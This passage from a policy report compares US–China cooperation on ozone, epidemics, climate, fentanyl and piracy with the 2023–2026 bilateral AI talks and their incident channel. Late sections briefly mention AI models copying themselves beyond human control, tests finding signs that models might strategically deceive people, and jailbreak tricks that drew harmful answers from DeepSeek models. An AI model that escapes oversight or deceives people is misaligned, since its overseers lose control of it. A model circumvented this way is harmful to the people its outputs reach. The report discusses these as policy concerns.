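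For China, the domestic benefits could be limited to health, energy supply, jobs, exports and payments from abroad, all of which economists can estimate before a decision. Reputation would then be a rival explanation. This narrower hypothesis predicts that China will not spend heavily on measures that help the climate and little else, such as capturing carbon dioxide from coal plants and burying it, which uses extra fuel and replaces no imports. The hypothesis would be wrong if China did this on a large scale for years, at its own expense and with no prospect of selling the equipment.

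A test may come sooner in the solar industry. China's factories can make about 1,200 gigawatts of panels a year, but the world installed only around 650 in 2025, and profits have been very low. Carbon Brief warns that a continued slowdown could turn clean energy into a drag on growth. If the hypothesis is right, Beijing would then let its climate effort weaken. If Beijing instead kept up the pace at a loss, and the benefits of cleaner air and energy security were too small to make up for that loss, the reason would have to be concern about warming or reputation.

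### Whether the United States fits

The United States fits the condition well on ozone, since the benefits to it of cutting CFCs would have exceeded the costs even if it had acted alone. Sunstein argued in *The World vs. the United States and China* (2008) that the opposite was true of both countries on climate. As the largest emitters, they would bear much of the cost of any serious agreement, and prominent forecasts placed neither among the countries that warming would hurt most. Since then, China has found domestic reasons to act that are weaker in the United States, which has plenty of oil and gas and sells fewer solar panels and batteries.

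Domestic costs and benefits can explain why the United States has been reluctant to cooperate, but not why it has repeatedly reversed its position. It has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, and its costs and benefits cannot have reversed each time. The cuts to the American disease-control staff in Beijing are just as hard to explain by national interest, since the posts cost very little compared with the value of even a small chance of detecting an epidemic earlier.

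Aklin and Mildenberger explain such reversals better. They see climate policy as a fight within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. In the United States, an election can shift the decision from one side to the other. China has the same kind of conflict, as its ministries' dispute over the ozone treaty showed, but the party in power does not change. The condition therefore works for either country only if "benefit" means a gain to the people who make the decision, who in the United States may be out of office in four years.

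## Other conditions that separated lasting from lapsed cooperation

A gain for the people in power can explain why a government starts to cooperate, but it explains less well why some joint work lasted for decades while other work stopped overnight, even though the same gains were still available. The table shows how the seven cases did on the three tests of durability and which of six other conditions they met: outside checks on promises, a standing body where the two governments met, protection from issue linkage, distance from military power and territory, little mutual blame for the threat's origin, and similar exposure to the threat.

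| Threat | Highest level reached | Change of government | Bilateral crisis | Discovered breach | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Verifiable commitments | Passed | Passed | Passed | Outside checks, standing body, protection from linkage, distance from military |
| Nuclear theft | Joint operations | Passed at civilian sites | Passed at civilian sites | Failed at weapons laboratories (alleged spying) | Standing body, little blame; at civilian sites also distance from military |
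| Climate change | Joint statements, some joint operations | Failed | Failed in 2022, later resumed | Not tested | Standing body, distance from military, similar exposure |
| Epidemics | Joint operations | Passed until 2017, then cut back | Failed over COVID-19 | No agreed finding | Standing body, distance from military, similar exposure |
| Terrorism | Information exchange, joint port screening | Passed, then faded | Faded without a clear break | Not tested | Standing body, little blame |
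| Financial collapse | Information exchange | Passed in 2009, failed in 2017 | Passed in 2008 | Partly passed (trade pledge broken, then renewed) | Standing body, protection from linkage, distance from military, similar exposure |
| Fentanyl | Joint operations | Passed in 2025 | Failed in 2022, passed in 2025 | Not tested | Standing body, distance from military |

### Six conditions compared

The ozone treaty is the only case that passed all three tests, and the only one in which outsiders could check a state's main promises by means it did not control. But verification helps only by exposing a government that stays in an arrangement and cheats. In most of the other cases, a government openly stopped cooperating, as China did when it suspended the climate and drug talks and the United States did when it left the Paris Agreement. Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal even though it had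 inspectors.

Whether cooperation lasted depended more on what a government would lose by walking out than on having a standing body, since every case had one at some point. Only the ozone treaty had a trade ban. Both governments also find it easier to support a multilateral body than a programme the other leads, according to CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*. During the pandemic they blamed each other and did not pool their vaccine research, but both gave substantial help to Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries.

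CSIS also stresses the importance of leaders' attention. In October 2023, a bipartisan group of American senators led by Chuck Schumer pressed Xi in person to act on fentanyl precursors. Biden and Xi agreed a month later to act on the precursors, and they reviewed the results when they met in Lima the next year, which gave their officials a deadline for showing progress. Leaders' attention is a good way to start joint work, but the work then depends on leaders who may lose interest or leave office.

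Protection from issue linkage can explain why an arrangement lasted only if there were signs of that protection before a crisis. Calling an arrangement protected because it survived would be circular. The best sign is again how much the two governments would lose by stopping, which was a lot for the financial talks of 2008 and little for the climate talks of 2022. Of the six conditions, this one fits the record best, although the reactor conversions in Africa also survived a trade war, and neither government would have lost much by abandoning them.

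Nuclear security provides the clearest evidence of how distance from military power affects cooperation, because the countries and the threat stayed the same. After 1999, the civilian institutes kept working together, while the weapons laboratories stopped. Yet Beijing suspended talks on climate and drugs over Taiwan, even though those subjects have little to do with weapons. Distance from the military makes cooperation easier to start but does not protect it from territorial disputes.

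Blame matters less to cooperation than the bitterness over COVID-19 suggests. China blamed rich countries for most of the damage to the ozone layer but still joined the treaty. The 2008 financial crisis began on Wall Street, and Washington and Beijing argued about its deeper causes while both spent heavily to end it. Jones's narrower claim, that where a threat originates affects whether governments treat it as a common problem, fits better. He expects the great powers to work together against cybercriminals in a small country, but not against a gang that one of them shelters. This made cooperation on COVID-19 hard, because an honest inquiry would have had to take place inside China and might have blamed the Chinese government, whose permission the investigators needed.

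Being similarly exposed to a threat helped the two countries cooperate in 2008, but it did not keep them cooperating on epidemics or climate. Similar exposure is also not necessary. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid China to help address ozone loss, which alarmed Americans more. The sea off Somalia and Yemen is a closer comparison.

### Warships against pirates

Fighting pirates takes warships, so it directly tests whether rivals' militaries can cooperate. China's first anti-piracy task force sailed for the Gulf of Aden on December 26, 2008. Erickson and Strange (2015), in *Antipiracy Operations in the Gulf of Aden*, call this China's first operational naval deployment beyond its immediate maritime borders. The UN Security Council had authorised foreign navies to act, and Beijing also obtained an invitation from Somalia's ambassador. Chinese ships escorted merchant vessels in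 convoys to deter attacks but did not hunt pirates, and by 2015 they had never detained one.

The United States, NATO and the European Union each led a multinational anti-piracy force, but China refused to put its ships under foreign command. The navies instead coordinated through Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE), a voluntary forum, which China used to fit its convoy schedule to those of Japan, India and South Korea. The joint exercises that the American and Chinese navies held in 2012, 2013 and 2014 were more fragile. In *Pragmatic Partners, the Unsung Story of U.S.-China Anti-Piracy Coordination*, Erickson and Strange report that China apparently cancelled an exercise in 2011 because of wider tensions, and they consider the multilateral coordination more valuable than the bilateral exercises.

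Military power was therefore no obstacle in itself. The patrols took place far from Taiwan, each navy kept its own command, and nobody had to reveal a weapon's design. The Chinese navy continued its deployments even though most of the escorting took place in the first six years. It had escorted nearly 6,000 ships by the end of 2014 and just over 7,000 by August 2026, when its 49th escort fleet was preparing to leave, according to Xinhua's *China to send new naval escort fleet to Gulf of Aden* (2026). The navy also had its own reasons to stay. Jones reports a growing conviction in the US Navy that China uses the deployments to train for operations around the world. *Far-sea capabilities on display* (Liang, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, presents the 378-day tour of the fleet before the 49th as a sign of the navy's "maturing capacity for sustained far-sea operations".

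The limits of the cooperation became clear in November 2023, when an Israeli-linked tanker sent distress calls from the Gulf of Aden. The Pentagon said three Chinese naval ships were nearby and did not respond, according to JNS (2023), a Jewish news agency.

That same month the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships in the neighbouring Red Sea. China stayed out of the American-led naval operation against them and abstained in January 2024 when the Security Council demanded that the attacks stop. Scott argues in *China's Calculated Inaction in the Red Sea Crisis* that China held back because the Houthis largely left Chinese ships alone. Some ships broadcast that their crews were all Chinese, and a Houthi spokesman promised Chinese and Russian vessels safe passage. Somali pirates had offered no such exemption. The comparison is imperfect, since China buys most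 of Iran's oil and would probably have refused American command in any case. Still, the Chinese navy was already nearby, and it did much less about attacks that mainly threatened others than it had done about piracy.

### Jones's case against expecting trust

Jones argues that great powers' interests align only in avoiding catastrophes such as extreme warming or a global depression. When the danger is less extreme, governments differ over who should pay, whose companies should gain and how fast to move. He thinks climate policy is a greater danger to the Russian government than climate change, because that government depends on oil and gas revenue.

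He also denies that working together calms a rivalry, and his main evidence comes from the Cold War. In 1956 the American and Soviet governments put the virologist Albert Sabin in touch with two Soviet colleagues. Sabin had a new oral polio vaccine but could not test it widely at home, where too many people had already received an older one. His virus strains reached the Soviet Union on dry ice within two years (Hotez 2017, *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*). When the Soviet health minister obstructed the trials, the virologist Mikhail Chumakov went over his head to the Kremlin. The researchers tested the vaccine on 10 million children and eventually gave it to 100 million people under 20, according to Hotez's *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2014).

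In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, called on the WHO's assembly in Minneapolis to eradicate smallpox. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* connects Zhdanov's visit to the new Soviet policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. The Americans at first preferred their own campaign against malaria, but from 1967 they put money and more than 100 technical staff into an intensified smallpox programme. The Soviet Union provided 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and the last case in the campaign occurred in 1977.

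CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* attributes this success to the WHO's role as go-between, each superpower's self-interest, and politicians mostly leaving the experts alone. The Soviet Union was importing hundreds of cases a year from India and Pakistan. The United States was spending $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so about two years of savings could cover the $32 million it spent on eradication. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, the programme's American director, Donald Henderson, raised this privately with Soviet officials and they resolved it. The campaign continued after this problem and through several changes of American president.

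The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, came between the polio trials and the joint smallpox campaign, and Jones concludes that the medical work did almost nothing to reduce tension. His view gained support in 1992, when a former senior official disclosed that the Soviet Union had secretly developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox as a weapon, according to the history website Not Even Past. Hotez believes that vaccine cooperation improved relations, but he offers little evidence apart from the vaccines themselves. The missile crisis shows only that cooperation did not prevent a confrontation, and nobody can say whether relations would have been worse without that cooperation. Still, governments have little evidence that funding joint health work will calm a rivalry.

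The seven cases only partly fit Jones's first claim. Interests did align in the 2008 emergency. But in 2020, as he acknowledges, the governments turned against each other even though a catastrophe had already arrived. The ozone treaty, which he does not discuss, is stronger evidence against the claim. Governments acted decades before the worst damage was due, and without much trust. The treaty paid reluctant governments and restricted trade with non-members, which aligned governments' interests long before a catastrophe could have.

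### Three ways to cooperate with a rival

Jones compares three strategies. In the first, governments negotiate about shared problems such as disease or climate separately from their disputes, as if there were no tension over Taiwan. John Kerry, as climate envoy, tried this with China in 2021. American critics accused him of ignoring human rights abuses, while China's foreign minister said that more cooperation was possible if Washington stopped interfering in China's internal affairs. The strategy works only if both governments keep the issues separate, and either can link them, as Beijing did in 2022. Other powers would also resist rules that Washington and Beijing had made without them.

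The second strategy is competitive pressure. Erickson and Collins (2021), in *Competition with China Can Save the Planet*, argue that anyone who asks Beijing for climate cooperation becomes a supplicant and has to make concessions first. They quote a Chinese spokesman's warning that such cooperation "is closely linked with bilateral relations as a whole". They propose that the industrial democracies instead tax goods according to the carbon emitted in making them. Suppose a Chinese mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide making a tonne of steel that it sells for $500, while a cleaner rival emits one tonne and charges $540. A tax of $50 per tonne emitted raises the prices to $600 and $590, so the Chinese mill has to become cleaner or lose the sale.

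Erickson and Collins were right about the linkage, as China showed in 2022. They were less right that serious cuts in China were a distant prospect, since its emissions have stopped rising without any such coalition. Their longer report, *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, warns of American concessions that China would not match, but China did respond to the American concession over fentanyl in 2023. Jones sees some merit in the pressure but doubts that other countries would tie their policies to a partner as changeable as the United States. He also notes that Biden's own chief economic adviser had called climate taxes a political non-starter. Jones's objection is stronger now that the United States is leaving the UN climate convention.

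Jones prefers a third strategy, which he calls "distrust and verify". As in Cold War arms control, negotiators would assume that the other side may cheat or change its mind. On climate, credible reports of each country's emissions would reassure the others and deter cheating. On disease, the WHO would ideally monitor outbreaks freely. As a fallback, Jones cites a proposal by Thomas Wright and Colin Kahl for a coalition of states that could close their borders to a country that seemed to be hiding an outbreak.

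Monitoring and penalties work much better together than apart. The provincial official in the earlier example loses 10 by reporting a cluster of cases and an average of 5 by staying silent. If outsiders discover the concealment only when an epidemic follows, one time in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 100 to make reporting the better choice. If monitors caught half of all concealed clusters, a penalty of 11 would be enough. The coalition would also have to avoid penalizing countries that report honestly. Even then, "distrust and verify" works better with a partner who might cheat than with one who might leave.

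### What engagement built

Defenders of engagement can accept much of this and still object that verification cannot replace relationships between officials. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies' *China-U.S. Strategic Collaboration* (2021) presents the Chinese version of this argument. It points out that the first five rounds of the economic dialogue, between 2006 and 2008, involved 30 face-to-face meetings and more than two dozen phone calls between ministers. When the financial crisis came, officials already knew whom to call and how far to trust them. These contacts take little effort to maintain but a long time to rebuild, so officials cannot create them in the first week of an emergency.

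American sources describe a similar loss. CSIS observes that in every major negotiation that worked over the past 45 years, the officials had authority and had taken the time to know each other, and that fewer such relationships exist now than before 2017. Chinese experts fear interrogation at the American border, and Americans fear detention in China. Engagement also benefited both sides. Through joint work on HIV in China, American researchers gained access to large amounts of data, and their Chinese partners greatly expanded treatment. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* credits four decades of scientific ties with advances in genomics, earthquake monitoring, energy efficiency and farming.

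The defenders add that American reversals broke as much cooperation as Chinese conduct did. For example, the United States left Kyoto, Paris and the WHO, and China concealed outbreaks and suspended talks. It is hard to say which country disrupted cooperation less often. The disruptions differed mainly in timing, since China tended to stop talking after a quarrel and resume later, while American reversals usually followed elections. Jones, who expects little from engagement, still calls the United States "a serially unreliable actor" on global problems.

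The Shanghai paper comes from a government-affiliated institute, openly selects "success stories" and blames Washington for closing almost every channel. Its case is stronger on finance than on epidemics, because contacts help most when the people involved have the power to act.

### Why seven cases prove little

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most seven. The cases also aren't independent. Beijing suspended the climate and drug talks on the same day in response to a single visit to Taiwan, so one decision is counted as two failures.

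These cases are also well known, often because they succeeded or failed dramatically. Quiet work such as earthquake monitoring attracts less attention, and proposals that officials rejected at the start leave little to study. Judgments such as "similar exposure" are partly subjective, and anyone who knows how a case ended may be inclined to see the condition that would explain it.

Most of the joint work began when relations were good or improving, so goodwill may have produced both the favourable conditions and the early success, rather than the conditions producing the success. China joined the ozone treaty while relations were still strained, but only after many other countries had. The current work on fentanyl began amid open rivalry, but it is only three years old. Rivals can sustain such work for longer, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against smallpox, but the Soviet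 Union traded little with the United States and had fewer ways than China to link one dispute to another.

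## US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

At the November 2023 summit in California where China agreed to resume its work on fentanyl, Biden and Xi also agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials have since held talks at least twice, once under Biden and once under Trump. The two governments have agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has accepted any limit on the AI its companies build.

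### One meeting in Geneva

The first meeting took six months to arrange. On May 14, 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, met a Chinese delegation in Geneva. The delegation included officials from agencies that deal with AI (the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator), but its leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who specialised in relations with the United States and headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

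American officials had said beforehand that their restrictions on technology exports were not open to negotiation. The Chinese delegation objected to the restrictions anyway, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they did not hold a second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

The United States and China cooperated more at the United Nations, where the resolutions they supported were not binding. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

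### The statement on nuclear weapons

The most specific result of the Biden years came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement.

Neither country gave up anything it was known to want. If software could launch missiles without a human decision, a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and the country that owned the software would be among the first hit in retaliation. Each government therefore has good reason to keep the promise whatever the other does.

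The promise is also narrow. If a president received a computer-generated warning that missiles would land in ten minutes, with a recommendation to counterattack, the government would keep its promise as long as the president made the decision, even if nobody had time to check the warning. An outsider also could not detect a breach, because the satellites used to count missile silos cannot show whether an engineer has changed the software that connects them.

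### From Busan to Washington

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. The White House described the outcome as a deal on trade, minerals and fentanyl, while Xi mentioned AI as one of several fields in which the two countries might cooperate. They agreed on new talks about AI in Beijing in May 2026.

Responsibility then passed from diplomats to the officials negotiating over tariffs, led on the US side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He was not keen on sharing the technology, and had warned in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Despite this concern about losing the race, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US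 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the discussion was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, omitting the earlier talks in Geneva. The omission may or may not have been deliberate, but the two governments were starting again with different people.

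At the White House on September 24, Xi said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reason to cooperate, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). The next day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House announced the new dialogue in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The paper was still right in a strict sense, because the two governments published separate texts and signed no agreement on AI. The table compares the American text with the one from China's State Council, which Xinhua reproduced.

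| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

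The sentences match so closely that officials must have agreed on most of the wording. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government kept the ordinary name. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the American text is probably no narrower in scope than the Chinese one.

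ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the announcement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI rules. The White House did not want the dialogue to produce such rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts saw some value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

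### What would trigger an alert

The governments have not publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear what would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

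Haste may be part of the explanation. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specifics in November. The remarks appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary suggests that officials first need to agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents to report, how fast, and what to do about a government that fails to report one.

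Its examples are models that escape or that people can no longer control. The Americans had proposed alerts about a different category, threats to national security. Criminals who used an American model to attack a Chinese power grid would threaten China's security even though the model had done what they told it to. If a model copied itself to an outside server and engineers deleted the copy within an hour, they would have briefly lost control of it without any obvious threat to China. An agreement that covered only one of these categories would leave the other government to learn of some serious incidents from the news.

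The threshold for warning the other government also matters. Suppose AI companies in one country record 200 episodes of odd behaviour a year, one of which is dangerous. If their government passes on all 200, the other government will probably miss the dangerous one, but waiting for certainty may delay the warning until it is too late.

Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline agreement, signed in June 1963, specified the equipment, the cable route and the language each side would write in. The AI channel has no such published terms. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to answer it, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

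The two armed forces agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If an AI system caused something that looked like a military attack, officials would have to know which of the two channels to use.

### The round due in November

The foreign ministry no longer seemed to be in charge on the Chinese side. When a reporter asked on October 8 when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the "competent authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026).

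Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to share lessons on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

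This went further than the September text, which had mentioned only "risks and benefits". Keeping human judgment in command is close to what Xi means by human control, so both governments had now named something like loss of control as a concern. But Bessent promised only to compare methods, so a company in either country could still release a model that failed every one of the other country's tests without breaking any agreement.

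It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI. China's published account of the meeting does not mention a separate session on AI. On November 24, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the "exchange" they had promised.

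### Shenzhen and the chip rule

Trump and Xi met on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for always keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same account, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

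Trump was less accommodating when he addressed the other leaders that day. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. He then said he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

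Opposition to "robust" regulation would rule out strict American laws as well as international ones, whereas if the administration opposed only "globalist" regulation, it could still regulate American companies and perhaps make a bargain with Beijing alone. "Globalist" fits better with the administration's earlier statements, since Kratsios had rejected "a globalist scheme of control" in September.

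A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting, AsiaOne reported. This may be the measure described in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), which said Washington had moved days earlier to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to such chips. A limit on remote access prevents companies that cannot import the chips from renting time on them in foreign data centres.

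The US government was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. China has vowed to retaliate against such curbs. The two governments were therefore discussing how to make AI safer while the United States tried to slow China's AI development. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had complained about this same combination.

### How far the talks have gone

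The two governments have reached the first of the four levels of cooperation, statements of intent, and are trying to reach the second, information exchange. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the September announcement are both statements of intent. Officials exchanged views in Geneva and New York, which reveals less than exchanging data or warnings. The incident channel would count as information exchange if either side used it to report something the other did not know. The governments have announced no joint operations and no commitments that an outsider could verify.

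The Geneva talks stalled under Biden and did not resume under Trump. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks sixteen months after Biden left office. It is less clear whether the two governments still stand by the statement on nuclear weapons. Neither appears to have renounced it, but Xinhua's list of the September results does not repeat it.

Trump's dialogue has not yet gone through a change of president. It may depend on him and Xi even more than most American diplomacy with China does, since Bessent said that their relationship now defined relations between the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The dialogue has not faced a serious crisis either. The chip rule did not lead Xi to withdraw from the talks, but he warned Trump in Shenzhen that American conduct over Taiwan could set back the whole relationship. The two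 governments have so far made few commitments to each other that either could breach.

Bessent and He, the trade negotiators in charge of the AI talks, meet often and have the authority to make decisions, which Yang and Chhabra largely lacked. But they also have to settle the tariff dispute. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne reported that any extension of the trade truce would probably wait until then. If the truce expires on January 10, Bessent and He will have to keep talking about AI while their governments raise tariffs on each other.

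## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

People who cite the earlier cases as models for the AI talks have to show that AI is similar enough. In several respects it isn't, and most of the differences make cooperation harder, though a few features of AI should make it easier.

### What makes AI a harder case

Manufacturers could give up CFCs because other chemicals did the same job at a modest extra cost. Advanced AI has no such substitute, and a country that holds back may lose sales and military strength to a rival that doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the rapid growth of investment in AI to its potential to increase a state's power.

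But a country can build AI more carefully without giving it up. A company that spends another month testing a model still has the model at the end. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, argues that the two countries are competing in many separate areas rather than in a single race with one winner. If he is right, a short delay in one area would seldom be decisive.

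The harm from a delay depends on how fast the technology is advancing. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *METR time horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, found that this length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since, though it forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

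At the faster rate, the length would grow about a hundredfold in two years, roughly the time between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. Even in six months it would triple. Negotiators can allow for this by agreeing on procedures instead of numbers. A promise to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons stays current, while a limit on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. The Montreal Protocol also let its members tighten the rules as they learned more.

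AI is also harder to monitor. Instruments in South Korea detected CFC-11 from Shandong, but a company can train and test an AI model without releasing anything outsiders could measure. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that this opacity makes intentions hard to verify, so each government first asks whether a proposal would help its rival. Still, outsiders could check a state's main promises in only one of the seven earlier cases. Without outside checks, the two countries cannot set verifiable limits, but they can share warnings and work together.

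Ozone scientists could tell governments which chemicals did the damage, but AI experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Governments also lack a proven remedy. As Sheehan (2026) observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, even leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

Such disagreement matters less when a precaution costs little. Suppose a disaster would cost a country 1,000 and a test would halve the chance of it. An official who puts the chance at 1 percent expects the test to save 5, while one who puts it at 10 percent expects it to save 50. If the test costs 3, both will want it. If it causes a long delay that costs 30, only the more worried official will. Reagan's cabinet also argued about the ozone science, but his economists found the first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals well worth their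 cost.

Private companies hold most AI technology, and DuPont's example is only partly encouraging, because DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell substitutes, whereas an AI company that slows down has nothing else to sell. Governments can nevertheless act quickly against AI companies. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from public use altogether, and the government later lifted its controls on that model. The Chinese government already requires companies to register and test their models.

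### What each capital means by "AI safety"

The two governments meant different things by "terrorism", and "AI safety" could cause the same problem. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries' views overlapped and resolved their own disagreements by discussion.

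| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lacking information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

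The two countries overlapped most on ordinary product quality. On dangerous capabilities, American officials wanted to know whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Models that evade human control came up much more often in the American documents than in the Chinese ones.

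The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and policy has changed since. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order no longer in force, and the Trump administration has avoided the word "safety". Knight and Singer (2026), in the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, write that China's concerns have widened beyond politically sensitive content. In September 2025 Chinese authorities warned that AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and could copy itself beyond human control. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had tested 18 language models for severe risks and found signs that several might strategically deceive people. Knight and Singer caution that China still has more rhetoric than policy on such risks.

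### What makes it an easier case

Few companies can build the most advanced models. Siddiqui and colleagues counted three established American ones in 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Montreal Protocol needed nearly every country to join, and in China it had to reach more than 1,000 small foam makers. Two governments could supervise a handful of AI companies much more easily. They lose this advantage when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, as most Chinese developers do.

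A model that malfunctions or escapes would probably do its first damage in its developer's own network. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests that self-preservation may make cooperation possible where formal regulation is not. Self-preservation also helped nuclear security, since a thief who steals uranium is already inside the owner's country.

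Misuse is different, because a criminal can use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital. Knight and Singer cite US government research on standard tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The tricks drew harmful answers from the Chinese company DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. The American government is not a neutral judge of Chinese products, but a gap that large would expose other countries to much of the risk.

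Safer systems also bring gains at home. A company whose model invents facts or writes defective code will lose customers, which may be why the two countries' documents agreed so closely on reliability. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* adds that neither country will keep allowing in the other's models without guarantees that they are secure. Chinese open models now account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that offers developers a choice of models, so their makers have sales to lose. The threat of exclusion might motivate them as the ozone treaty's trade ban motivated Chinese refrigerator makers. It would be less effective if they suspected Washington would shut them out however safe their models were.

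Pursuing these gains at home may not reduce the worst dangers. Filters on China's coal plants cleaned the air without reducing carbon dioxide. Similarly, an AI company can fix the faults its customers notice without making its models easier to control.

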